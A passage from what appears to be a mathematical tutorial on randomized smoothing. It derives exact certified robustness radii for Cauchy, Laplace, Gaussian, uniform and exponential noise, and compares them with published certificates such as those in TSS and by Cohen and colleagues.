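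### Cauchy noise

The Cauchy density q(z) = 1/(π(1 + z²)) is bell-shaped, but its heavy tails fall only like 1/z². Log-concave densities have tails that fall at least exponentially fast, so the Cauchy density is not log-concave. Its cumulative distribution function is F(z) = 1/2 + arctan(z)/π.

Suppose that class A has p = 0.9. The half-line formula gives a radius of F⁻¹(0.9) = tan(0.4π) = 3.078. To check it, look at the likelihood ratio for a shift t:

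Q(z)/P(z) = (1 + z²)/(1 + (z − t)²).

The ratio of the shifted density to the original is 1 at z = t/2, rises to a peak a little beyond t, and then falls back towards 1 in the far right tail. A rival class whose 10% probability lay in that tail would gain little from the attack, so the worst-case classifier assigns it an interval around the peak instead.

We can find the interval exactly. For κ > 1, the condition Q(z) > κP(z) becomes

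(κ − 1)z² − 2κtz + κ(1 + t²) − 1 < 0.

This holds between two roots a and b, with

a + b = 2κt/(κ − 1) and ab = (κ(1 + t²) − 1)/(κ − 1).

At the edge of the certified radius, the rival's interval has probability 1/2 under Q. In terms of arctangents, this means arctan(b − t) + arctan(t − a) = π/2, which holds when (b − t)(t − a) = 1. Substituting the sum and product of the roots turns the left side into t²/(κ − 1) − 1, so κ = 1 + t²/2. The roots then satisfy

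a + b = 2t + 4/t, ab = t² + 3 and b − a = 2√(t² + 4)/t.

Under P the interval must have probability 1 − p. The subtraction rule for arctangents gives

tan(π(1 − p)) = (b − a)/(1 + ab) = 2/(t√(t² + 4)).

A right triangle with sides 2 and t√(t² + 4) has hypotenuse t² + 2, so sin(π(1 − p)) = 2/(t² + 2), and therefore

t = √(2/sin(π(1 − p)) − 2).

For p = 0.9, the sine is 0.3090 and t = 2.115. The interval runs from 1.684 to 4.437 and has probability 0.9294 − 0.8294 = 0.1 under P. Relative to the shifted centre, it runs from −0.431 to 2.322, so its probability under Q is 0.8706 − 0.3706 = 0.5. The rival therefore ties with A at a shift of 2.115.

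This shift is also the smallest at which a tie can happen. For κ > 1, the midpoint of the rival's interval always lies to the right of t, so moving the noise slightly further right increases the interval's probability. The rival's worst-case share therefore grows with t throughout the relevant range.

The half-line certificate is unsound, and by a wide margin. At a shift of 3, which it accepts, it puts A's share at 0.525, but the true floor is 0.334, reached when the rival holds the interval from 2.06 to 7.26. The error grows with the vote share:

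| p | Exact radius | Radius if we assume a half-line |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.184 | 1.376 |
| 0.9 | 2.115 | 3.078 |
| 0.99 | 7.853 | 31.821 |

A half-line with probability p under P is one of the regions the adversary may choose, so its probability under Q is at least the minimum. If the half-line is not the worst-case region, using it therefore makes the lower bound too high and the certified radius too large, whereas a loose inequality only makes the radius smaller than necessary.

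Splitting the Cauchy shift into steps underestimates A's guaranteed share, so the certificate remains valid. At a shift of 2.115, applying the exact floor twice, once for each half, gives 0.442 rather than 0.5.

### Flat pieces and bounded support

A ratio that never decreases may still stay constant for a while. For Laplace noise with scale λ, proportional to exp(−|z|/λ), and a shift t,

L(z) = (|z| − |z − t|)/λ.

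For Laplace noise with scale λ, the log-likelihood ratio of Q to P is −t/λ to the left of 0 and t/λ to the right of t, and it rises linearly in between. Because the ratio is constant on each side, many classifiers can be equally bad. With λ = t = 1 and p = 0.9, the rival class can occupy the half-line beyond 1.61 or the interval from 1 to 1.78. Each has probability 0.1 under P and 0.272 under Q, so the lower bound on A's probability under Q is 0.728 in both cases. The half-line formula remains exact, although a half-line is only one of the worst regions.

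Flat pieces become straight segments of the worst-case curve, because the curve's slope is κ. For Laplace noise, the curve has a segment of slope e^(−t/λ) at low vote shares and another of slope e^(t/λ) at high ones. Dong and colleagues compute the part between them, which is a piece of a reciprocal function.

Bounded support makes the ratio 0 at some points and infinite at others, as in the earlier example with uniform noise on an interval. The result of that example extends to uniform noise on any set S. If w is the fraction of S outside the overlap of S and its shifted copy, then

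β_δ(p) = max(0, p − w).

This is the growth formula of Yang and colleagues written for class A instead of for its rival.

If a share w of the shifted noise lands where the original noise has zero density, even a unanimous vote guarantees the class a probability of only 1 − w at the shifted input. With uniform noise from −λ to λ, this floor is at most 1/2 for any shift of λ or more, so no vote can certify such a shift. Gaussian and Laplace noise have positive density everywhere, so a unanimous vote would give a floor of 1 at any distance.

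### Worst-case regions in two dimensions

In more than one dimension, log-concavity restricts the worst-case region but doesn't fully determine its shape. A log-concave density is log-concave along every straight line, so on each line parallel to δ the ratio never decreases in the direction of the attack. The worst-case classifier can therefore assign each line to A up to some switching point and to the rival beyond it. The noise density determines how the switching point varies from line to line. Unless stated otherwise, the cases below are in the plane, with x at the origin and the shift δ = (t, 0) to the right.

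Round noise has a density that depends only on the distance from the centre. For Gaussian noise, the switching point is the same on every line, so a straight vertical boundary separates A from the rival. For the density proportional to exp(−‖z‖₂/λ), the log ratio L satisfies λL = ‖z‖₂ − ‖z − δ‖₂. This difference is constant along hyperbolas, so the boundary of the rival's region curves around δ. High above the axis, a point is almost equally far from both centres, so the ratio exceeds the threshold only much further to the right.

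Rotationally symmetric noise with heavy tails behaves like the Cauchy example. If the density is proportional to (1 + ‖z‖₂²)^(−a) with a > 1, the algebra that gave an interval there gives a disc centred on the axis beyond δ. Any line that misses the disc lies entirely in A.

Discs can also appear with Gaussian noise if the defender uses a different noise level at each input. In *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*, Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2022) let the standard deviation be σ₀ at x and σ₁ at the attacked input, so the squared terms in L no longer cancel. The rival's worst region is a ball if σ₀ > σ₁, and everything outside a ball if σ₀ < σ₁.

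The difference in noise levels is itself evidence about which input produced z, and each coordinate adds a little of this evidence to L. For CIFAR-10's 32 × 32 colour images, which have 3,072 values each, the paper shows that with p_A = 0.999 no certificate is possible between two inputs, however close together, if σ₁ is below 0.953σ₀.

For diamond-shaped noise, proportional to exp(−‖z‖₁/λ), the coordinates are independent Laplace variables. A shift to the right leaves the second coordinate's factor unchanged, so the ratio depends only on the first coordinate and a vertical line is again a worst-case boundary. A diagonal shift (s, s) gives a different picture. For a threshold κ > 1, let c = λ log κ. The rival takes the points that satisfy

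z₁ > c/2, z₂ > c/2 and z₁ + z₂ > s + c/2,

which form a quadrant with its corner cut off.

Cube-shaped noise, with density proportional to exp(−‖z‖_∞/λ), produces large regions where the likelihood ratio is constant. The density depends only on the coordinate with the largest absolute value, so a shift of t to the right changes the density only where that coordinate is the first one, before or after the shift. In two dimensions, the ratio has its highest value, e^(t/λ), in the wedge z₁ ≥ t + |z₂| on the right and its lowest, e^(−t/λ), in a matching wedge on the left. It equals 1 above and below the centre, and it changes between these values in narrow bands.

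The rival fills the right-hand wedge and its bands first. Any further share has to come from the plateau, where the ratio is 1 and the attack doesn't increase the rival's probability. For very small shifts in d dimensions, Yang and colleagues calculate that the right-hand wedge has probability only 1/(2d). However, the noise is correspondingly large, because its largest coordinate has an average size of dλ.

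If the noise is uniform on one of these shapes, the loss is the fraction of the shape's area that the shift uncovers. For shapes of area 1, a shift of 0.1 to the right uncovers a strip with 10% of the square's area, a crescent with 11.3% of the disc's, and 13.6% of the diamond's along its two left-hand edges. A diagonal shift of the same ℓ2 length swaps the losses of the square and the diamond, because each is the other turned by 45 degrees. The disc's loss stays the same.

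## Closed forms for Gaussian, Laplace and uniform noise

We can work out the certified radius by hand for Gaussian, Laplace and uniform noise. The threshold rule gives the worst-case region, and the radius is the size of shift at which that region's probability under the shifted noise falls to one half.

### Gaussian noise

Let the noise on each coordinate be Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and let Φ be the cumulative distribution function of a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so Φ(0.84) ≈ 0.8 and Φ⁻¹(0.8) ≈ 0.84. The log-likelihood ratio L(z) is an increasing function of δ·(z − x), so the points where L(z) is below a threshold form a half-space whose boundary is perpendicular to the attack δ.

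To place the hyperplane, let s = δ·(z − x)/‖δ‖₂, which is how far the noisy input lies from x in the direction of the attack. Under P, s is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, however many coordinates the input has. The half-space s ≤ c has probability Φ(c/σ), which equals p when c = σΦ⁻¹(p). Under Q, s has mean ‖δ‖₂ and the same standard deviation, so the half-space has probability

β_δ(p) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ).

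This floor is above one half as long as the expression inside the outer brackets is positive. The certified ℓ2 radius is therefore

R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

If 80% of the noisy copies of a photograph get the label "hummingbird" at σ = 0.5, the certified radius is 0.42. An attacker limited to that radius can change a single pixel value by up to 107 on the 0–255 scale.

If we also know p_B, the ceiling on a rival's share, 1 − β_δ(1 − p_B), equals Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖₂/σ), because Φ⁻¹(1 − p) = −Φ⁻¹(p). Class A stays ahead while its floor is above this ceiling. Because Φ is increasing, we can compare the expressions inside the brackets, and the radius is

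R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

When p_B = 1 − p_A, the radius is σΦ⁻¹(p_A) again. With p_A = 0.8 and p_B = 0.05, the radius is 1.24σ, while σΦ⁻¹(p_A) is only 0.84σ. In the worst case at that distance, A and the rival each have 34% of the vote and the other classes share the rest. The formula can also certify a class with less than half the vote. For example, the radius is 0.51σ when p_A = 0.4 and p_B = 0.1.

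A radius of σ requires a vote share of 84.1%, 2σ requires 97.7%, 3σ requires 99.87%, and 4σ requires 99.997%.

Cohen and colleagues argue that larger images can have larger certified radii because they tolerate more noise, even though the formula for the radius doesn't depend on the number of pixels. Suppose we enlarge a 56 × 56 picture to 224 × 224 by copying each pixel into a 4 × 4 block. A classifier can average each block to recover the small picture with a quarter of the noise. It can therefore handle σ = 2 on the large picture as well as σ = 0.5 on the small one, and its certified radius is four times as long. The ℓ2 distance between any two pictures is also four times as long, so the radius is the same relative to those distances.

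### The certified set is exactly a ball

For Gaussian noise with p_A + p_B ≤ 1, Cohen and colleagues construct a failing classifier for each shift δ longer than R. It returns A on the half-space s ≤ σΦ⁻¹(p_A) and a rival B on the half-space s ≥ σΦ⁻¹(1 − p_B). Under Q, B's share is larger than A's exactly when ‖δ‖₂ > R.

This result covers sets of any shape, so a certificate based only on p_A and p_B can't include any shift longer than R, even in a direction that happens to be harmless for images. The certified set is an ℓ2 ball because Gaussian noise is the same in every direction and β_δ therefore depends on δ only through its ℓ2 length.

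We can now derive the earlier result that the radius is exact for a two-class linear classifier. Let f return A where w·x + b > 0 and the other class where it is negative, for some list of weights w and a number b. On a noisy input, the score w·(x + ε) + b is Gaussian with mean w·x + b and standard deviation σ‖w‖₂. If x is on A's side, then

p_A = Φ((w·x + b)/(σ‖w‖₂)),

and σΦ⁻¹(p_A) = (w·x + b)/‖w‖₂. This is the distance from x to the boundary, and the noise level has cancelled. If x is at distance 4 from the boundary, σ = 2 gives a vote share of 97.7% and σ = 4 gives 84.1%, and both give a radius of 4. The share is above one half exactly when x is on A's side, so smoothing leaves this classifier's decisions unchanged.

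For a neural network, σ doesn't cancel, because the decision regions are not half-spaces. Raising σ increases the certified radius only if the vote share falls slowly enough.

### A second proof, from rates of change

*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) derives the same radius by bounding how fast a vote share can change as the input moves. Cohen and colleagues credit the underlying result to both this paper and a 2019 paper by Levine, Singla and Feizi.

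Let a(x) be the probability that f returns A on x + ε, and start with σ = 1. If x moves in the direction of a unit vector v, a(x) changes at the rate

E[h(x + ε)(v·ε)],

where h is the probability that f returns A at a point and the average runs over the noise. To bound this rate, we ask which h makes it largest if A's share is p. The answer is to give A the points with the largest v·ε until the quota is full, which is a half-space again. The proof in Salman and colleagues is an exchange argument. If some other h were best, we could move probability from points outside the half-space to points inside it, keep the total at p, and get a larger average.

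For the half-space, the rate is φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), where φ is the standard Gaussian density. By the chain rule, the rate of change of Φ⁻¹(a(x)) is that of a(x) divided by φ(Φ⁻¹(a(x))), so it is at most 1. For general σ, it is at most 1/σ per unit of distance, which means that Φ⁻¹(a(x)) is 1/σ-Lipschitz.

A shift δ lowers Φ⁻¹ of A's share by at most ‖δ‖₂/σ and raises Φ⁻¹ of any other class's share by at most the same amount. Another class can therefore match A's share only if 2‖δ‖₂/σ is at least Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B), which gives the radius found above. These bounds are tight because, for a linear classifier, Φ⁻¹(a(x)) changes at the full rate of 1/σ as x moves straight towards the boundary.

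Bounding Φ⁻¹(a(x)) instead of a(x) matters because a Lipschitz bound on a(x) limits the radius even for a unanimous vote. Salman and colleagues also prove that a(x) is Lipschitz with constant √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 at σ = 1, which gives a radius of at most 0.63σ. This constant is twice as large as it needs to be, since φ(Φ⁻¹(p)) never exceeds φ(0) ≈ 0.40, but halving it only raises the limit to 1.25σ.

A single constant that bounds how fast the share changes must cover the fastest case, which occurs when the share is one half. The maximum rate is 0.40 there but 0.027 at a share of 0.99, so a class with nearly all the votes can initially lose them only about one fifteenth as fast as a class with half of them. The transformed share Φ⁻¹(a(x)) accounts for this difference.

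### Laplace noise

Suppose each coordinate has independent Laplace noise with density exp(−|z|/λ)/(2λ), and the attacker changes only the first coordinate, by t > 0. If z is the noisy input's first coordinate measured from x, the likelihood ratio is e^(−t/λ) for z < 0, e^((2z − t)/λ) for 0 ≤ z ≤ t, and e^(t/λ) for z > t.

Under P, half of the noisy inputs fall to the left of 0, so the ratio equals its minimum with probability 1/2. It equals its maximum with probability ½e^(−t/λ). These two values are point masses, meaning that each has positive probability. With Gaussian noise, the ratio has no point masses. The remaining probability, ½(1 − e^(−t/λ)), is spread over the values in between. With λ = t = 1, the three probabilities are 0.500, 0.184 and 0.316. Under Q, the probabilities of the minimum and maximum are swapped, and the probability of the values in between is still 0.316.

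The worst-case classifier gives A the half-line up to a cut c, and the curve β_t has one piece for each place where the cut can fall:

- If p ≤ 1/2, the cut is to the left of 0 and β_t(p) = e^(−t/λ) p.
- If p is between 1/2 and 1 − ½e^(−t/λ), the cut is between 0 and t and β_t(p) = e^(−t/λ)/(4(1 − p)).
- If p is larger still, the cut is to the right of t and β_t(p) = 1 − e^(t/λ)(1 − p).

For the middle piece, solving 1 − ½e^(−c/λ) = p gives e^(c/λ) = 1/(2(1 − p)). Substituting this into the half-line's probability under Q, ½e^((c − t)/λ), gives the formula in the list.

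At p = 1 − ½e^(−t/λ), where the middle piece meets the last one, both formulas give one half. The shift at which A can just be tied therefore satisfies 1 − p_A = ½e^(−t/λ), and the radius is

R = −λ log(2(1 − p_A)).

At this shift, the rival's share under P equals the probability of the upper point mass, so the rival's region is exactly the points to the right of t. The shifted noise is centred at t, so half of its probability lies there. For a longer shift, the rival's region must also include some points from the middle, where the ratio is lower.

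Only the last piece of the curve matters for certification, and it is the straight line that differential privacy gives with η = t/λ and γ = 0. The privacy argument therefore gives the tight radius for two classes. The shift can multiply the other class's probability, 1 − p_A, by at most e^(t/λ), so A is certified while e^(t/λ)(1 − p_A) < 1/2. The test of Lecuyer and colleagues compares this upper bound with a separate lower bound on A's probability, e^(−t/λ) p_A, which is loose here. At p_A = 0.9, their test gives a radius of 1.10λ, while the tight radius is 1.61λ.

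*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* derives the same radius for a change to one coordinate and credits the certificate to Teng and colleagues and to Levine and Feizi. It notes that the one-coordinate calculation alone doesn't cover the rest of the ℓ1 ball. The growth factor covers the rest, because the triangle inequality limits the ratio to e^(‖δ‖₁/λ) in every direction. *Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing* (2020) covers the whole ball with a lower bound of the form κp minus a penalty, as in the last section, and takes the largest penalty over all shifts in the ball before it chooses κ. This method gives the same radius for Laplace noise and σΦ⁻¹(p_A) for Gaussian noise.

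### The runner-up under Laplace noise

The half-line formula also gives an exact radius for Laplace noise when we know p_B. A's floor is F(F⁻¹(p_A) − t) and the rival's ceiling is F(F⁻¹(p_B) + t), where F is the Laplace distribution function. They meet at

t = (F⁻¹(p_A) − F⁻¹(p_B))/2.

For p_A ≥ 1/2, inserting the Laplace F⁻¹ gives −(λ/2) log(4p_B(1 − p_A)). For p_A below 1/2, it gives (λ/2) log(p_A/p_B).

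*TSS* (2020), which extends smoothing from added pixel noise to image transformations such as blur, derives a different formula. For p_A > 1/2 and p_B < 1/2, its radius is

−λ log(1 − p_A + p_B).

This radius is sound, but it is smaller than the exact one unless p_B = 1 − p_A. With u = 1 − p_A and v = p_B, the exact radius is −(λ/2) log(4uv) and this one is −(λ/2) log((u + v)²). Since (u + v)² − 4uv = (u − v)², the two are equal only when u = v.

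With p_A = 0.8 and p_B = 0.05, the exact radius is 1.61λ, while the formula in *TSS* gives 1.39λ. At 1.39λ, A has at least 31% of the vote and the rival at most 20%, so the radius can be larger. At 1.61λ, A's minimum share and the rival's maximum share are both 25%.

The difference arises when p_B is smaller than 1 − p_A, because A's cut at the true break-even then falls between 0 and t, where A's floor follows the curved middle piece. The proof in *TSS* replaces the curve with the straight line of the last piece, which lies below it. This reduces the radius most when the votes outside A are spread over many classes. As p_B goes to 0 with p_A fixed at 0.8, the radius in *TSS* never exceeds 1.61λ, while the exact radius grows without limit.

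*TSS* also has a separate formula for p_A = 1/2, −λ log(2p_B), which is twice the exact radius. The proof takes A's lowest probability after a shift of t to be 1/2, but A can occupy exactly the half-line to the left of 0, whose probability falls to ½e^(−t/λ). With p_B = 0.01, the formula certifies shifts up to 3.91λ, but the exact limit is 1.96λ if there are enough other classes to hold the remaining votes. At a shift of 3λ, A's probability can then be as low as 2.5% while one rival's is 20%. In practice, a lower bound p_A obtained from samples is almost never exactly 1/2, so the error should rarely matter, but an implementation should not copy this formula.

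### Uniform noise on a cube

Let the noise be uniform on the cube from −λ to λ in every coordinate. As before, the floor for uniform noise on any set is β_δ(p) = max(0, p − w), where w is the fraction of the set outside its shifted copy.

For a cube, we can write out this fraction. In coordinate i, the two cubes overlap on a fraction 1 − |δ_i|/(2λ) of their width, or on none of it if |δ_i| ≥ 2λ. While every |δ_i| is below 2λ,

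w = 1 − (1 − |δ_1|/(2λ)) × … × (1 − |δ_d|/(2λ)).

If the attacker changes one coordinate by t, then w = t/(2λ). The floor p_A − t/(2λ) reaches one half at

R = 2λ(p_A − 1/2).

This is the ℓ1 radius, because w is at most ‖δ‖₁/(2λ) for every δ. That bound holds because a point lies outside the overlap only if at least one of its coordinates is out of range. Lee and colleagues published the certificate in 2019, and Yang and colleagues later used it in experiments on ImageNet.

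With the runner-up condition, p_A falls by w and p_B rises by w, so A stays ahead while 2w < p_A − p_B. The radius becomes λ(p_A − p_B). For p_A = 0.8 and p_B = 0.05, it is 0.75λ instead of 0.6λ. The formula in *TSS* agrees with the half-line result here, unlike in the Laplace case, because F⁻¹(p) = 2λ(p − 1/2) is a straight line.

The converse for Gaussian noise has no counterpart here, because the set of certified shifts is larger than the ℓ1 ball. At p_A = 0.9, a shift in a single coordinate is certified up to an ℓ1 norm of 0.8λ. The limit rises to about 0.90λ if the shift is split equally between two coordinates, and to about 1.02λ if it is spread thinly over a great many. The ball touches the edge of the certified set only at its corners, on the axes. *TSS* states its condition in terms of the product, so it certifies the full set.

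### Coordinates with different noise levels

All three formulas extend to noise with a different scale in each coordinate, as long as the scales are the same before and after the attack. Dividing each coordinate by its own scale turns the problem into one with equal scales and doesn't change any vote share. With Gaussian noise of standard deviations σ_1, …, σ_d, the certificate covers every δ for which

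√((δ_1/σ_1)² + … + (δ_d/σ_d)²) < Φ⁻¹(p_A).

With Laplace scales λ_1, …, λ_d, the certification condition is that |δ_1|/λ_1 + … + |δ_d|/λ_d is below −log(2(1 − p_A)). The certified set is a stretched ball for Gaussian noise and a stretched diamond for Laplace noise. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Anisotropic Randomized Smoothing* (2022) gives an ℓ1 radius for this kind of Laplace noise but works mainly with the Gaussian case.

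The smallest scale determines the largest ordinary ball inside a stretched set. If half the coordinates have σ = 1 and the others σ = 0.25, the ℓ2 radius is 0.25Φ⁻¹(p_A). Reporting only this radius leaves out most of what the certificate covers. Uneven noise can still be useful if concentrating it on unimportant pixels gives the classifier a higher vote share.

### Radii at equal variance

To compare the three noises, give each coordinate the same standard deviation σ. The uniform cube then has half-width λ = √3σ, and the Laplace scale is λ = σ/√2. The comparison uses ℓ1 radii, which raises no difficulty for Gaussian noise. The ℓ2 length of a change is never more than its ℓ1 length, and the two are equal when the attacker changes one coordinate, so σΦ⁻¹(p_A) is also the tight ℓ1 radius. With σ = 0.5 and p_B = 1 − p_A, the radii are:

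| p_A | Uniform | Gaussian | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.173 | 0.127 | 0.079 |
| 0.8 | 0.520 | 0.421 | 0.324 |
| 0.9 | 0.693 | 0.641 | 0.569 |
| 0.95 | 0.779 | 0.822 | 0.814 |
| 0.99 | 0.849 | 1.163 | 1.383 |
| 0.999 | 0.864 | 1.545 | 2.197 |

Uniform noise gives the largest radius for vote shares up to about 0.933, Gaussian noise between about 0.933 and 0.954, and Laplace noise above that.

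The order reverses because the radius is a quantile of the noise. For all three densities, it equals F⁻¹(p_A), the point with a share 1 − p_A of the noise above it. When p_A is only a little above one half, this point is close to the centre, and its distance from the centre shrinks as the density there rises. At equal variance, the central density is 0.71/σ for Laplace noise, 0.40/σ for Gaussian noise and 0.29/σ for uniform noise. An attacker who shifts the noise slightly therefore moves more probability across the centre with Laplace noise than with the other two.

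For p_A close to 1, the quantile lies in the tail. Uniform noise never exceeds 1.73σ in magnitude, so its radius can't exceed 1.73σ however close p_A is to 1. Laplace noise has the heaviest tail of the three, and its radius grows by 1.63σ each time 1 − p_A falls by a factor of ten. The Gaussian radius grows by 1.04σ when p_A goes from 0.9 to 0.99 and by 0.76σ when it goes from 0.99 to 0.999, and the steps keep shrinking. For uniform noise, the same two steps are 0.31σ and 0.03σ.

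The table holds p_A fixed across the columns, but a real network doesn't necessarily get the same vote share under each noise. Two noises with equal variance can damage an image differently, and a network can be trained to classify more accurately under one than under the other. The choice between them therefore also depends on measured vote shares.

### Noise that only adds

The same reasoning applies when the attacker can push in only one direction, as with Gaussian blur in *TSS*. A Gaussian blur replaces each pixel by a weighted average of its neighbours, and its strength is the squared radius of the blur. *TSS* proves that blurring with strength α and then with strength β is the same as blurring once with strength α + β. If the defender takes a vote over copies with random extra blur, the noise is a single non-negative number, and an attacker who has already blurred the picture can only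 shift the distribution of the total blur upward.

Exponential noise, with density e^(−z/λ)/λ for z ≥ 0, suits this problem. After an upward shift t, the likelihood ratio is 0 below t and e^(t/λ) above it. The floor is therefore 1 − e^(t/λ)(1 − p), or 0 if that is negative, and the radius is −λ log(2(1 − p_A)), as for Laplace noise. Exponential noise has standard deviation λ and Laplace noise has √2λ, so at equal variance the exponential radius is √2 times the Laplace radius. With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, it is 0.805, more than any entry in that row of the table.

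For any log-concave density, the radius against upward shifts is F⁻¹(p_A) − F⁻¹(1/2), the distance from the median of the noise to its p_A quantile. The median was 0 in the symmetric cases. *TSS* applies this formula to folded Gaussian noise, the absolute value of a Gaussian variable. At σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, the radius is 0.805, which matches the radius for exponential noise to three decimals. At p_A = 0.99, it is 1.577, compared with 1.956 for exponential noise.

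The gain holds only if the attacker cannot shift the input downward. Under a downward shift of t, exponential noise guarantees A a probability of at least e^(−t/λ) p_A, because the shift multiplies the density on the original support by e^(−t/λ). The radius in that direction is λ log(2p_A). At σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9 this is 0.294, about half the Laplace radius.

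## From one attack direction to a whole norm ball

The Neyman–Pearson lemma gives the worst base classifier for one shift δ, but a certificate has to hold for every shift in a ball. The closed forms above are extended to the whole ball by arguments specific to each noise distribution. The Gaussian density is rotationally symmetric, and simple inequalities cover the ℓ1 ball for Laplace and uniform noise. Other densities need a general argument.

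### Why one direction is not enough

Suppose the noise is round, meaning that q depends only on the ℓ2 distance from the centre. We can then rotate any shift onto any other of the same length without changing the noise, so β_δ(p) depends only on ‖δ‖₂. For an attacker with an ℓ2 budget, we therefore only need to check shifts in one direction.

Shorter shifts need no separate check if the density also falls with distance from the centre. For a threshold κ, the lower bound is κp − E_P[max(κ − e^L, 0)], and the expectation equals κ minus the integral of min(κP, Q). That integral adds up, over all density levels, the volume shared by a ball around x and a ball around x + δ. The shared volume shrinks as the centres move apart, so the expectation grows with ‖δ‖₂ and the lower bound falls.

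Most other pairs of noise and norm lack this symmetry, so one direction may be worse than another. Yang and colleagues point out that the distance the noise can move along a single direction before A loses its majority is therefore only an upper bound on the certified radius.

With uniform noise on the cube from −λ to λ, an ℓ2 attacker and p_A = 0.9, A keeps its majority up to a shift of 0.8λ along a coordinate axis. If the attacker spreads a shift of ℓ2 length r equally over all d coordinates, each one moves by r/√d, and the fraction of the original cube outside the shifted one is 1 − (1 − r/(2λ√d))^d. For a CIFAR-10 image, with d = 3,072, this fraction reaches p_A − 1/2 = 0.4 at r = 0.018λ, so the calculation along the axis overstates the radius by a factor of 43.

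The worst direction can also depend on how far the attacker goes. Suppose the noise has two independent Cauchy coordinates, the attacker has an ℓ1 budget and p_A = 0.99. An attacker who changes only one coordinate has to move it by 7.85 to cause a tie. If the attacker instead splits this budget equally, each coordinate moves by 3.93. The square where both coordinates lie between 2.4 and 12.4 has probability about 1% before this attack and about 60% after it. A rival class that occupies the square would then win, so 7.85 is not a valid ℓ1 radius.

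*Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing* takes the largest penalty over the ball before choosing κ, which gives a lower bound that is always sound. The bound is exact if a single shift has the largest penalty for every κ, and the paper reports that this holds in the cases it studies. If the shift with the largest penalty changes with κ, the bound can be too low. We still have to find the largest penalty over the ball, which is easy only when the noise and the ball are symmetric enough.

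### The differential method

Yang and colleagues avoid the search over long shifts by dividing the attack into tiny steps and bounding how much each step can reduce A's vote share. Their differential method generalizes Salman and colleagues' proof, which bounds how fast a vote share can change under Gaussian noise. The method tracks b(x), the probability that f returns any class other than A on x + ε. Before the attack, b is at most 1 − p_A, and A keeps its majority as long as b stays below one half.

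Let the input move in a direction u whose length is 1 in the attacker's norm. Moving the noise a tiny distance r in this direction multiplies the density at the noise value ε by about 1 + r·s_u(ε), where

s_u(ε) = −u·∇log q(ε)

and ∇ stands for the list of partial derivatives. We call s_u the score. It is the log-likelihood ratio L per unit of distance for a very short shift. If h is again the probability that f returns A at a point, b grows at the rate

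E[s_u(ε)(1 − h(x + ε))].

For Gaussian noise with σ = 1, the score is u·ε, as in the proof by Salman and colleagues.

We don't know which noise values make f output something other than A, only that they have some total probability p. The rate is largest if they are the values with the highest scores, taken in decreasing order until their total probability reaches p. This is the knapsack argument again, with the score in place of the likelihood ratio. If many noise values tie at the last score, the worst region includes only enough of them to bring its probability to p.

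We still need to choose the direction u. For a fixed region, the rate is the dot product of u with a fixed vector. This is linear in u, so it reaches its maximum over a convex ball at a corner. The ℓ1 ball has 2d corners, two on each axis. The ℓ∞ ball has 2^d, the vectors whose entries are all 1 or −1. The ℓ2 ball is round, so every point on its surface counts as a corner. *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (2020), whose certificate also uses the gradient of the vote share, finds its smallest ℓ1 and ℓ∞ radii at the same kinds of corner.

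Let ω(p) be the largest rate over all regions of probability p and all corners u. Yang and colleagues call this quantity Φ(p), but their Φ is not the Gaussian distribution function.

The noise has the same shape around every input, so the bound holds all along the straight path from x to x + δ. Wherever b equals p, it grows by at most ω(p) per unit of distance. To raise b from p to p + dp, the attacker must therefore cover a distance of at least dp/ω(p). Adding up these distances gives the certified radius

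R = ∫ dp/ω(p), with p running from 1 − p_A to 1/2.

The proof covers densities with kinks, such as the Laplace density, but jumps need an extra term. For uniform noise, the score is zero inside the set, so a shift changes the density only at the edge, where the noise reaches points it could not reach before. For uniform noise on a convex set of volume 1, ω(p) is the maximum, over the corners u of the norm ball, of ‖u‖₂ times the volume of the set's projection along u. For the cube [−λ, λ]^d and an ℓ1 attacker, the rate is 1/(2λ) for every p, and the integral gives the familiar radius 2λ(p_A − 1/2).

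### Independent log-concave noise against ℓ1 attacks

Let the coordinates of the noise be independent, each with the same symmetric log-concave density q₁ and distribution function F. All corners of the ℓ1 ball are then equivalent, so we can let the attacker move the first coordinate upward. The score depends only on the first noise coordinate z and equals −q₁′(z)/q₁(z). This never decreases in z, because log q₁ is concave. The fastest-growing region of probability p is therefore the half-space z > c with 1 − F(c) = p, and

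ω(p) = ∫ −q₁′(z) dz = q₁(c),

where z runs from c to infinity. When c moves right by dc, p falls by q₁(c) dc. Each term dp/ω(p) is thus a step of length dc, and the integral measures the distance from c = 0, where p = 1/2, to c = F⁻¹(p_A), where p = 1 − p_A. The ℓ1 radius is

R = F⁻¹(p_A).

This radius is tight in every dimension. Suppose f returns A wherever the first coordinate exceeds that of x by at most F⁻¹(p_A). Then A's vote share at x is p_A, and it falls to one half when the attacker raises the first coordinate by F⁻¹(p_A).

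The half-line formula derived earlier for a change to a single coordinate now certifies the whole ℓ1 ball, without a separate argument for each density. For example, the logistic density has F⁻¹(p) = λ log(p/(1 − p)). With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, its ℓ1 radius is 0.606, between the Laplace radius of 0.569 and the Gaussian radius of 0.641.

The calculation of ω(p) works for every p, including those above one half. So if a(x) is the vote share of any class, F⁻¹(a(x)) changes by at most 1 per unit of ℓ1 distance, just as Φ⁻¹(a(x)) does per unit of ℓ2 distance for Gaussian noise with σ = 1. By the same reasoning as in the Gaussian case, the runner-up radius (F⁻¹(p_A) − F⁻¹(p_B))/2 holds throughout the ℓ1 ball, not just for changes to one coordinate.

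When noise has a different scale in each coordinate, the ordinary radius covers only part of the certified set. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) proposes comparing defences by the size of the whole set, using a measure that equals the ordinary radius when all the scales are equal.

### Cube-shaped noise with a tail

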